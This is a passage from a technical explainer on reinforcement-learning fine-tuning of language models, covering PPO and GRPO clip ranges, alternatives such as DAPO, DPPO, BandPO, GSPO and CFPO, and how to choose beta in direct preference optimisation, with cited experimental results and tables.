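A modest change in the learning rate can produce a large change in the clip fraction. Suppose the log-ratios in a batch follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. With a clip range of 0.2, about 1.4 per cent of tokens fall outside the range. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the standard deviation, which raises the share to about 21 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since real log-ratios have more extreme values than a bell curve.

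The number of gradient steps per batch has a similar effect. Lambert explains that when a batch is split into minibatches, the policy has already changed by the second one, so clipping can occur even in a single pass. Repeating the whole batch moves the ratios further with every pass, and Lambert advises against more than about six passes.

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) tested both sources. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, with up to 16 passes per batch. GRPO's clip fraction rose with the number of passes. Training became unstable at about 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. In separate runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, splitting each batch into eight minibatches did not cause collapse by itself. Training with four passes was also stable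 alone, but it could collapse when combined with more minibatches.

Their comparison of libraries also shows why clip fractions from different codebases may not match. TRL's GRPO trainer supported repeated passes but not minibatch updates, while verl supported both, so the same recipe could produce clipping in verl and none in TRL. Within one codebase and with the same settings, a clip fraction that keeps rising is a more useful warning than any particular level.

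Stale samples in asynchronous runs also raise the clip fraction, because each update made after a response was generated adds to that response's log-ratio before the optimiser first trains on it.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token, which can raise the clip fraction even if the policy has not changed. Compressing the weights to speed up generation makes the differences larger. In one test with 4-bit weights, Verma found that 18.6 per cent of token ratios lay outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If the error is unrelated to the advantage, only about half of these tokens lose their gradient, because the updates for the rest push their ratios back towards the range, although Verma writes that PPO silently clips all of the tokens outside it.

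Some libraries recalculate the old probabilities with the training software, which hides the disagreement. Every ratio then starts at 1 and the clip fraction starts at zero, but the responses still come from a slightly different policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should approach 100 per cent accuracy on these problems. One method did so when it measured change from the sampler's probabilities, but with recalculated probabilities the disagreement grew and accuracy collapsed.

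Keeping the sampler's probabilities also avoids recalculating them. Qi and colleagues estimate that this would cut training computation by about a quarter. A team comparing clip fractions should first check which probabilities its code uses in the denominator of the probability ratio.

### Rare tokens and common tokens

PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability. In a large vocabulary, this restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. Suppose a token with a positive advantage goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.002. Its ratio is 2, above the limit of 1.2, so PPO stops raising it. If another such token goes from 0.80 to 0.95, its ratio is 1.19, so PPO keeps raising it, although it has gained 150 times as much probability. A token that starts above 0.833 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

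A measure called total variation captures how much probability has moved across the whole vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(a) - 1|\,\big]$$

Here $\rho(a)$ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of token $a$, and the average on the right covers every possible token. PPO applies its limit to the ratio for the sampled token alone, which Qi and colleagues describe as a noisy single-sample estimate of that average. They accept that this may suffice when there are few possible actions, but a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely.

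Clipping slows the rise of a rare token's probability but does not prevent it, because each round starts from the updated probability. At 20 per cent per round, a token needs 35 rounds to go from 0.001 to 0.5. But the policy also has to sample the token for it to be rewarded, and at a probability of 0.001 it samples the token about once in a thousand tries.

Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, points to another difference from robot control. If the same action in the same situation sometimes has a positive advantage and sometimes a negative one, the ratio that maximizes the clipped objective is at or within the clip limits. If the advantage is always positive, any ratio above the upper limit is equally good, so the objective gives no incentive to reduce it. A language model seldom produces the same context twice after the first few tokens of a response, so mixed advantages probably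 restrain the ratio less than they did in the robot experiments.

Li and colleagues measured which tokens PPO's clipping affected when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The upper limit on tokens with probabilities below 0.2 accounted for about 20 per cent of all clipping, and about 60 per cent during the first 50 steps. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly in those steps. When entropy collapses, the policy gives nearly the same answer every time and has few alternatives left to learn from.

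Clipping can affect important tokens. Liu and colleagues found that a limit of 1.2 often clipped words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to begin a new step in an argument. At 1.28, clipping shifted towards common words and punctuation, such as "is", "the" and the comma.

### DAPO's range of 0.2 and 0.28

DAPO sets separate lower and upper clip limits so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise faster. It keeps the lower limit on the probability ratio at 0.8 and raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher. A token with a positive advantage can then go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 in 26 rounds instead of 35. Many later projects copied the 1.28 limit.

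Liu and colleagues tested Clip-Higher on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both base models and versions further trained as assistants. Raising the upper clip limit slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy in the assistant models, but it barely affected entropy in the base models and sometimes reduced their accuracy. They attribute the difference partly to the base models' very low clip fraction, since a wider range can directly help only tokens that were reaching the old limit.

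The gains on assistant models were probably small in absolute terms. These models were already good at mathematics, so further training raised their accuracy by only about 2 per cent in the baseline runs.

Li and colleagues also compared the two ranges on four models that had been trained beyond the base stage. Clip-Higher raised the average score by 2 to 3 percentage points on three of them and lowered it by 0.7 points on the fourth. A team that inherits 0.28 therefore has some reason to keep it if the model has already had instruction or reasoning training, but little reason to add it for a base model.

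For base models, the lower limit may matter as much as the upper one. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's range, then removed one or both limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing the upper limit kept entropy high but improved learning little. Removing the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed and performance fell. Removing both made training fast and stable. This suggests that the two limits need adjusting together, and that copying only a new upper limit can miss most of the benefit.

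### Limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the ratio with a limit on how far the whole distribution has moved. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), drops a token from the update only if the update is pushing the token's ratio further from 1 and the divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold. Calculating the divergence over a full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so they treat the vocabulary as having two entries, the sampled token and everything else. Total variation then reduces to the change in the sampled token's probability. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens separately gave similar results.

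BandPO, a method from Li and colleagues, clips as PPO does but calculates a separate range for each token. The range runs from the lowest to the highest probability the token could have while the whole distribution stays within a chosen divergence of the old one. Both limits occur when all the other tokens' probabilities are rescaled in proportion, so a single equation gives them both. The table shows how far a token's probability can move before the gradient stops, with KL(old‖new) limited to 0.05 nats.

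| Old probability | Clip range of 0.2 | DAPO, 0.2 and 0.28 | BandPO, KL limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0.0008 to 0.0013 | 0 to 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.64 to 1 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

The rare token can now become 54 times as likely in one round, while the range for the most common token is much narrower than before. Its probability can no longer jump from 0.80 to 0.95, which ordinary clipping permits.

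DPPO's two-entry version and BandPO stop the gradient at the same points when they use the same divergence and the same limit. For total variation, BandPO's limits on the ratio are $1 \pm \delta/p$, where $p$ is the old probability and $\delta$ is the allowed change. Multiplying by $p$ gives $p \pm \delta$, which is DPPO's rule. The two projects' results therefore support the same basic idea, though on different models.

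DPPO's strongest evidence is that blocking at most 0.5 per cent of updates was enough to stabilise training. On the 1,460 solvable problems, Qi and colleagues started with an unstable method that had no limit on updates. They then blocked only those with a negative advantage in which the sampled token's probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. Blocking only falls of 0.8 or more did not stabilise training. Clipping can therefore matter even when the clip fraction is low, because a few large changes to high-probability tokens can determine whether training is stable.

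In larger tests, Qi and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's range, reached better final scores and remained stable in all five configurations, while the other methods often became unstable. It also raised a learned reward faster in two RLHF experiments with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model won about 80 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, which is some evidence that the faster rise in reward was not just faster overoptimisation.

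BandPO's results come from GRPO runs that differed only in the clipping rule. The scores are average percentages of correct answers on one AMC and two AIME problem sets, all from American school mathematics competitions.

| Model | Clip range of 0.2 | DAPO, 0.2 and 0.28 | BandPO, KL limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
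| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

BandPO scored highest on every model, but its lead over DAPO's range was as small as 0.8 points. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times but didn't report the spread for this comparison, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. When they loosened BandPO's limits on common tokens to match DAPO's, average scores fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four models. This suggests that BandPO benefits from its tighter limits on common tokens as well as from its looser limits on rare ones.

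These runs also show that the overall clip fraction is a poor guide to entropy. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO and ordinary clipping had similar clip fractions, but entropy ended at about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with ordinary clipping. Clip-Higher halved the clip fraction and kept entropy about as stable as BandPO did. Logging the clip fraction separately for rare and common tokens, and for the upper and lower limits, would have shown the difference.

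Neither method gives a practical guarantee that an update will improve the policy. Qi and colleagues derive a guarantee, but it subtracts a correction of up to $2\xi T(T-1)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward, $T$ the response length and $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ the largest total variation at any position. With rewards of 0 or 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, keeping the correction below 0.1 requires total variation of at most about 0.0002 at every position. Thresholds that work in practice are far higher, so the support for them comes from experiments.

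### GSPO's range near 0.0003

GSPO uses a single ratio per response, and Verma gives its clip limits as about 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. In a 1,000-token response, one token that becomes 20 per cent more likely raises the ratio to 1.00018. Three such tokens raise it to 1.00055, past the upper limit.

In GSPO, an average log-ratio of 0.0004 per token adds up to 0.4 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the whole response can become about 1.5 times as likely before clipping begins. The same limit allows an increase of 4 per cent at 100 tokens and a factor of about 55 at 10,000 tokens. Using GSPO on much longer or shorter answers therefore changes how much the probability of a whole response can increase before clipping, even if the configured clip range stays the same.

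Using GRPO's clip range of 0.2 with GSPO would in effect turn clipping off, since a 1,000-token response could become $10^{79}$ times as likely before reaching the limit. Verma blames this mistake for a failure at the first step, but the lack of clipping alone can't explain that failure if every ratio started at 1. The step may have included several minibatch updates, or the sampler and trainer may have assigned different probabilities to the same tokens from the start.

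Verma recommends GSPO mainly for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. After an update, the router may choose different sub-networks for the same token, which can sharply change the token's probability. According to Verma, each update changes about 10 per cent of these choices, and GRPO's clip fraction at the upper limit can approach 1 within 50 steps. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, which averages out many of these jumps. But Verma notes that GRPO can remain stable on such models with a low learning rate, and DPPO stabilised them while still working on individual tokens.

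### Replacing the clip with a penalty

Çağatan and colleagues remove clipping altogether. Their method, Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO), maximises

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho - 1)^2$$

for each token, where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ the probability ratio. With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, ordinary clipping pushes at full strength until the ratio reaches 1.2 and then stops. CFPO's push falls to half strength at 1.1 and to zero at 1.2. Beyond that it reverses, so at 1.4 it pulls the ratio back as strongly as it first pushed it out. The number 0.2 is still there, but it now sets the point to which the ratio returns.

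In the mathematics experiments, CFPO learned more slowly than GRPO at first and reached similar accuracy on most tests. It did worse on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, at two of the three model sizes. Its main benefit was tolerating more passes over each batch, though two of the base models still broke down at 16 passes.

The differences were larger in RLHF. Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a learned reward, with either clipping or CFPO.

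| Test | Before RLHF | Clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for answer length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

CFPO preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than clipping did, and less of its win rate came from longer answers. But CFPO restrains updates even inside the clip range, where ordinary clipping does nothing, so it is stricter at the same $\varepsilon$. Çağatan and colleagues ran both methods with a library's default settings, so a lower learning rate or fewer gradient steps might have given clipping some of the same advantages.

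Shrinking the clip range does not reliably prevent policy drift or overoptimisation. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the usual penalty for drift from the reference policy with an entropy bonus. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, drift between successive policies kept growing even with clip ranges as small as 0.0001, and the policy still overoptimised its reward. They used only one seed per setting, and the entropy bonus may have contributed to the drift. The result is still consistent with how clipping works, because clipping never limits the first gradient step on a new batch.

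### Evidence on model size

The best upper clip limit may fall as models grow, but the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.20 to 0.32 on the assistant versions of Qwen3. The 4-billion-parameter model improved steadily up to 0.32, which they describe as an apparent scaling law, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28. They tested only two model sizes, and the smaller model's optimum could be above 0.32, since they tried nothing higher.

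Li and colleagues found that a KL limit of 0.05 for BandPO beat both 0.03 and 0.10 on their models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They conclude that smaller models are more sensitive to this choice, because the other two limits lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 per cent and the larger model's by 2 to 3 per cent. In percentage points, the losses were much closer, at 1.6 to 1.7 for the smaller model and 0.9 to 1.4 for the larger. Much of the apparent difference comes from the smaller model's low starting score. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

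Larger models may tolerate more reuse of each batch. When Çağatan and colleagues trained base models with GRPO, the ones with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters collapsed at 8 passes over each batch, and the one with 7 billion lasted until 16. They did not test models above 8 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues went up to 30 billion and found that DPPO kept its advantage over clipping. This supports using DPPO at that size but does not establish one threshold for every size.

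In these experiments, raising the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28 usually changed scores by a few points, while too many passes over a batch or a mismatch between sampler and trainer could make a run fail. A team moving an inherited configuration to a larger model should therefore check the number of passes and the sampler-trainer mismatch before fine-tuning the clip range.

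## Choosing beta in direct preference optimisation

Beta is the only constant in the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no clip range. In practice, the policy's drift from the reference policy depends at least as much on the learning rate, the data and the length of the run as on beta, although the derivation suggests that beta controls it.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

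The derivation starts from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, $\pi^*$. Taking the logarithm of its formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

Putting this reward back into the objective shows why no other policy does better. For any policy $\pi$ and prompt $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda \ln Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

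The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Finally, Rafailov and colleagues replace $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, write $\beta$ for $\lambda$, and look for the weights that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. The loss for one pair is $-\ln\sigma(\beta g)$, where $g$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

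### What beta does to the gradient

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial g}\big[-\ln\sigma(\beta g)\big] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$$

Training on each pair therefore pushes its two answers apart with a strength of $\beta$ times a weight, $\sigma(-\beta g)$. The weight starts at 0.5, when the policy and reference are identical, and shrinks as the gap $g$ grows.

| Gap between the log-ratios | Weight at beta 0.01 | Weight at beta 0.1 | Weight at beta 0.5 |
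|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 nats | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 20 nats | 0.45 | 0.12 | Below 0.0001 |
| 200 nats | 0.12 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |

At a beta of 0.1, a gap of 20 nats cuts a pair's weight to 0.12. At 0.01 the same cut takes 200 nats.

The factor of $\beta$ in front of the gradient matters less than it seems. Common optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor on every gradient mostly cancels. Beta still determines how large the gap for a pair must be before the pair stops contributing. If a run at beta 0.01 ends with typical gaps of 20 nats, its pairs are still contributing at nine-tenths of their initial strength. The run stopped there because the data ran out or the learning rate reached zero, and beta had little effect on the stopping point. Copying a beta without its learning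 rate and number of steps therefore copies only part of the setting.

### Why beta does not fix the drift

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as built into the loss implicitly, through the reference model. This holds for a policy that matches $\pi^*$ on every possible response, but the training loss covers only two answers per pair and depends only on the gap between their log-ratios. Log-ratios of +10 and −10 give the same loss as −90 and −110. In the second case, both answers have become far less probable, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the data, where it doesn't affect the loss.

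*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) includes a three-answer example that shows how loose the constraint can be. The data contain two comparisons of the first two answers, with opposite results, and none involving the third. If the reference gives each answer a probability of one third, then at any value of beta the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy gives the first two answers equal probability. A policy identical to the reference therefore has the same loss as one with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which has drifted 0.99 nats out of a possible 1.10.

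The same paper reports a test with a small recurrent network, one preference pair and betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. At all three values, training moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences not in the data, although results varied a lot between repeated DPO runs.

The constraint also disappears when labels never conflict. If 90 per cent of labellers prefer one answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln 9/\beta$, or 22 nats at a beta of 0.1. If a pair has only one label, the recorded preference is unanimous, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Only conflicting evidence from similar pairs, or the end of training, then limits the gap.

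DPO runs have ended far beyond the KL targets of 6 to 10 nats from early RLHF work. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three seeds per method. DPO ended at 29.6 nats with 1.4 billion parameters and at 64.3 nats with 2.8 billion. At the larger size they also ran an iterative version, in which a reward model labels fresh answers from the current policy. It ended at 28.1 nats with almost the same reward-model score as ordinary DPO. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones 63 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for ordinary DPO, so the extra drift did not produce better summaries. To know how far its DPO policy has moved, a team has to sample answers from it and measure the KL directly.

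### Where 0.1 came from

The beta value of 0.1 began as a default in an appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 paper. They used it unless they noted otherwise, and the main exception was Reddit summarisation, where they used 0.5. They wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned beta. They did vary it from 0.05 to 5 on a film-review task, but they did so to compare how much reward different methods earned at each level of KL, not to find the best setting. Since they used a value five times larger for summarisation, even the original work does not support one beta for every task.

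Later projects inherited these settings partly by reusing code. Rafailov and colleagues built their 2024 experiments on the original DPO code and kept its hyperparameters except where noted.

DPO settings also spread through published recipes for assistant models. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) points to Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face, and to Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, open recipes from the Allen Institute for AI. Their developers tuned DPO's settings for their own models and datasets, and other teams generally reuse such configurations on related models. This assumes that the settings transfer, which few had checked across model sizes. Roitman's guide now calls a beta of 0.1 standard, but that label reflects wide use and adds no evidence for the value.

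### Betas of other losses

Several related methods have a beta in the same position, but a value that is moderate in one can be extreme in another. Rafailov and colleagues write three of the losses as functions of $z = \beta g$: $-\ln\sigma(z)$ for DPO, $(z-1)^2$ for identity preference optimisation (IPO), and $\max(0,\,1-z)$ for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The table gives the slope of each loss at a beta of 0.1, where a positive number means the loss pushes the gap wider.

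| Loss | Gap of 0 nats | Gap of 5 nats | Gap of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| IPO | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| SLiC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In this form, the IPO loss is lowest when the gap is exactly $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at a beta of 0.1, and training narrows any gap wider than that. SLiC stops widening the gap at the same point, while DPO has no point at which it stops. At a beta of 0.01, the IPO target rises to 100 nats.

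A DPO beta cannot be converted to a SimPO (simple preference optimisation) beta. SimPO's reward leaves out the reference policy, so its beta cannot control distance from that policy. A team that switches from DPO to any of these losses should treat beta as a new setting.

### Overoptimisation at seven betas

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on how DPO fails as the constraint loosens. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using each of the three losses with seven values of beta. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

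Win rates rose with KL and then fell, the same pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found with a separate reward model. With smaller values of beta, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data, and their win rates then declined as KL kept rising. The usual single pass through the data can therefore be too long, and a team that saves only the final model may lose its best checkpoint.

The smallest model did worst, reaching much higher KL than the larger models at the same betas and beginning to overoptimise almost at once. In RLHF with a fixed reward model, by contrast, policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same KL. A likely reason for the difference is that a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker reward model. IPO kept KL lower than DPO did at the same beta, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

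The formula for RLHF, $d\,(a - b\ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of KL, fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form can't be determined from these data. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The rise and fall in win rate is better supported than the exact KL at which it peaks. Shorter tests on Gemma 2 with Anthropic's dialogue data showed a similar pattern.

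Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly predicted the win rate. A falling probability for the preferred answers was not a clear warning sign either. When the supervised model has already learned from those answers, their average log-ratio is roughly the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. Win rates improved at first as the log-ratio fell and declined only later.

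### A joint search on Qwen3

Mahadik and colleagues published a much larger test in October 2026, using about 11,800 GPU-hours. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on one instruction dataset, then ran DPO on 258,622 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO. They trained every model with the same nine configurations, combining learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added further settings at each size where the results looked promising. They evaluated the models on four chat benchmarks, scored by another language model, and seven fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and common sense.

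The choice of configuration could matter more than the use of DPO itself. At 4 billion parameters, in a grid where learning rate and beta each varied eightfold, the best configuration scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which gives the better model an 84.5 per cent chance of winning a comparison. The gain from DPO over the supervised model was 176 points, and the worst configurations ended below that model.

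The next table shows the best tested configuration for each size. Each entry gives the learning rate in millionths, then beta.

| Model | All eleven benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 |

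The best learning rate rose as model size increased from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then fell twentyfold by 14 billion. At the two largest sizes, the learning rate that worked best on the fixed tests was ten times as high as the one that worked best on the chat benchmarks.

Beta looks more stable, but 0.01 was the lowest value in the grid, so the best value could be lower. The shared grid stops at 0.04, with 0.08 added at 4 billion parameters, so the main experiment does not test 0.1. A preliminary search ranged up to 1, and its lowest validation losses came at betas between 0.011 and 0.064. However, that search started from differently trained supervised models, and validation loss turned out to be a poor guide to quality. These results are a reason to include values well below 0.1 in a search, but they do not show that 0.1 is wrong for a given model.

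### Moving settings to another size

To test whether settings transfer between model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared configurations on each model and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings for the two smallest models had a correlation of 0.70, and those for the three largest had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between a small and a large model was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so configurations that ranked high on a small model tended to rank low on a large one.

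The results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model are less reliable than the rest because the two judge models ranked its configurations differently. The correlation between their rankings was −0.27, compared with at least 0.90 at every other size. The reversal between smaller and larger models does not depend on the 0.6-billion-parameter model alone, since the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model also differed from those for the larger ones.

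Transfer regret measures how well a copied setting performs on a new model, on a scale from 0 (the best of the nine configurations on that model) to 1 (the worst). The best single configuration across all benchmarks was a learning rate of 4e-6 with a beta of 0.01 at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 billion, that configuration had a regret of 0.997, although the best one there used the same beta and half the learning rate. At 8 billion its regret was 0.29, so the gap in model size did not predict the regret. Regret also doesn't measure the loss in benchmark points, and a regret of 1 can be a small loss when all nine configurations score similarly.

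Configuration rankings transferred no better between models of similar size from different families. The rankings for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B had a correlation of −0.40.

Each configuration was trained with only one seed, so some of these differences are due to chance. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the split between small and large models, because independent noise would not make the three largest agree. It matters more for close comparisons, such as whether a beta of 0.01 or 0.02 is better at one model size.

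### Moving settings to another dataset

Changing the preference data had an even larger effect on the big models. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine configurations with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, starting from the same supervised models. Entries again give the learning rate in millionths, then beta.

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
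|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other.

The content of the data may not fully explain why the best settings differ between Dolci and UltraFeedback. One pass over Dolci takes about 2,031 steps, while UltraFeedback takes 469. At the two largest model sizes, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is about 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback, so the higher learning rate may have partly made up for the shorter run. Run length does not obviously explain why the best beta moved from the lowest value to the highest. UltraFeedback's best settings also lie at the upper edge of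 the grid, so the true optimum could be further out. Training on 60,000 randomly chosen Dolci pairs would separate the effect of content from that of run length. Until then, a team that changes the size of its dataset should expect to retune, even if the new pairs resemble the old ones.

### Validation loss and early checkpoints

Comparing the DPO loss on held-out pairs is a poor way to choose beta, though it takes the least compute. In the Qwen3 runs, the configuration with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.53 across all benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, it was the worst configuration for chat.

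Part of the problem is that the loss depends on beta. A policy with a gap of 20 nats on a pair has a loss of 0.60 at beta 0.01 and 0.37 at beta 0.04, though its answers are the same. Comparing losses only between runs with the same beta removes this effect, but Mahadik and colleagues found that the correlation with the benchmark ranking still varied from −0.67 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.67 at 14 billion. For a fixed policy, the share of pairs ranked correctly does not depend on beta. This measure ordered the learning rates almost perfectly at the two smallest model sizes but was of little use at larger ones.

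Early benchmark scores were much more informative. After 600 steps, about 30 per cent of training, the ranking of settings on all benchmarks had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that ranked first at 600 steps also ranked first at the end, whereas the setting copied from the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked last.

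The UltraFeedback runs gave similar figures for chat at 30 per cent of training, with correlations of at least 0.65. At 20 per cent, one model's correlation was only 0.08. For two of the three Llama models, the setting that led at 20 per cent also finished first; for the third, it had a regret of 0.145.

Early scores are therefore safer for narrowing a list of candidates than for picking the winner. Running nine configurations for 30 per cent of training and finishing the best three takes as much compute as 4.8 full runs, excluding evaluation. The early checkpoints in this study came from full-length runs, so each candidate should start with the full run's learning-rate schedule rather than one that falls to zero by the 30 per cent mark.

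### Dynamic beta

If the best beta depends on the data, a method could adjust it during training. Wu, Xie and colleagues proposed one such method, β-DPO, in 2024, and Mahadik and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that results depend on both beta and the kind of preference pair. Mahadik and colleagues keep beta fixed in their own runs, so they do not test whether adjusting it would transfer better.

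Beta can vary between prompts in the derivation, with each prompt having its own KL coefficient, and $Z(x)$ still cancels because both answers share the prompt. But two pairs with the same prompt must have the same beta, since a single optimal policy for that prompt has only one coefficient. The same problem arises if beta depends on which batch a pair is in. Such a rule may still work, but it is a way of weighting the data and no longer follows from the KL-penalised objective.

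Raising beta on a pair with a doubtful label limits how far the policy eventually follows that label, but makes the policy follow it faster early in training. The total push on a pair is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$, so when the gap $g$ is zero, a pair at beta 0.2 pushes twice as hard as one at 0.1. The optimiser's rescaling does not remove this difference, because both pairs contribute to the same gradient. The pair with the higher beta pushes less only once the gap exceeds 8.8 nats.

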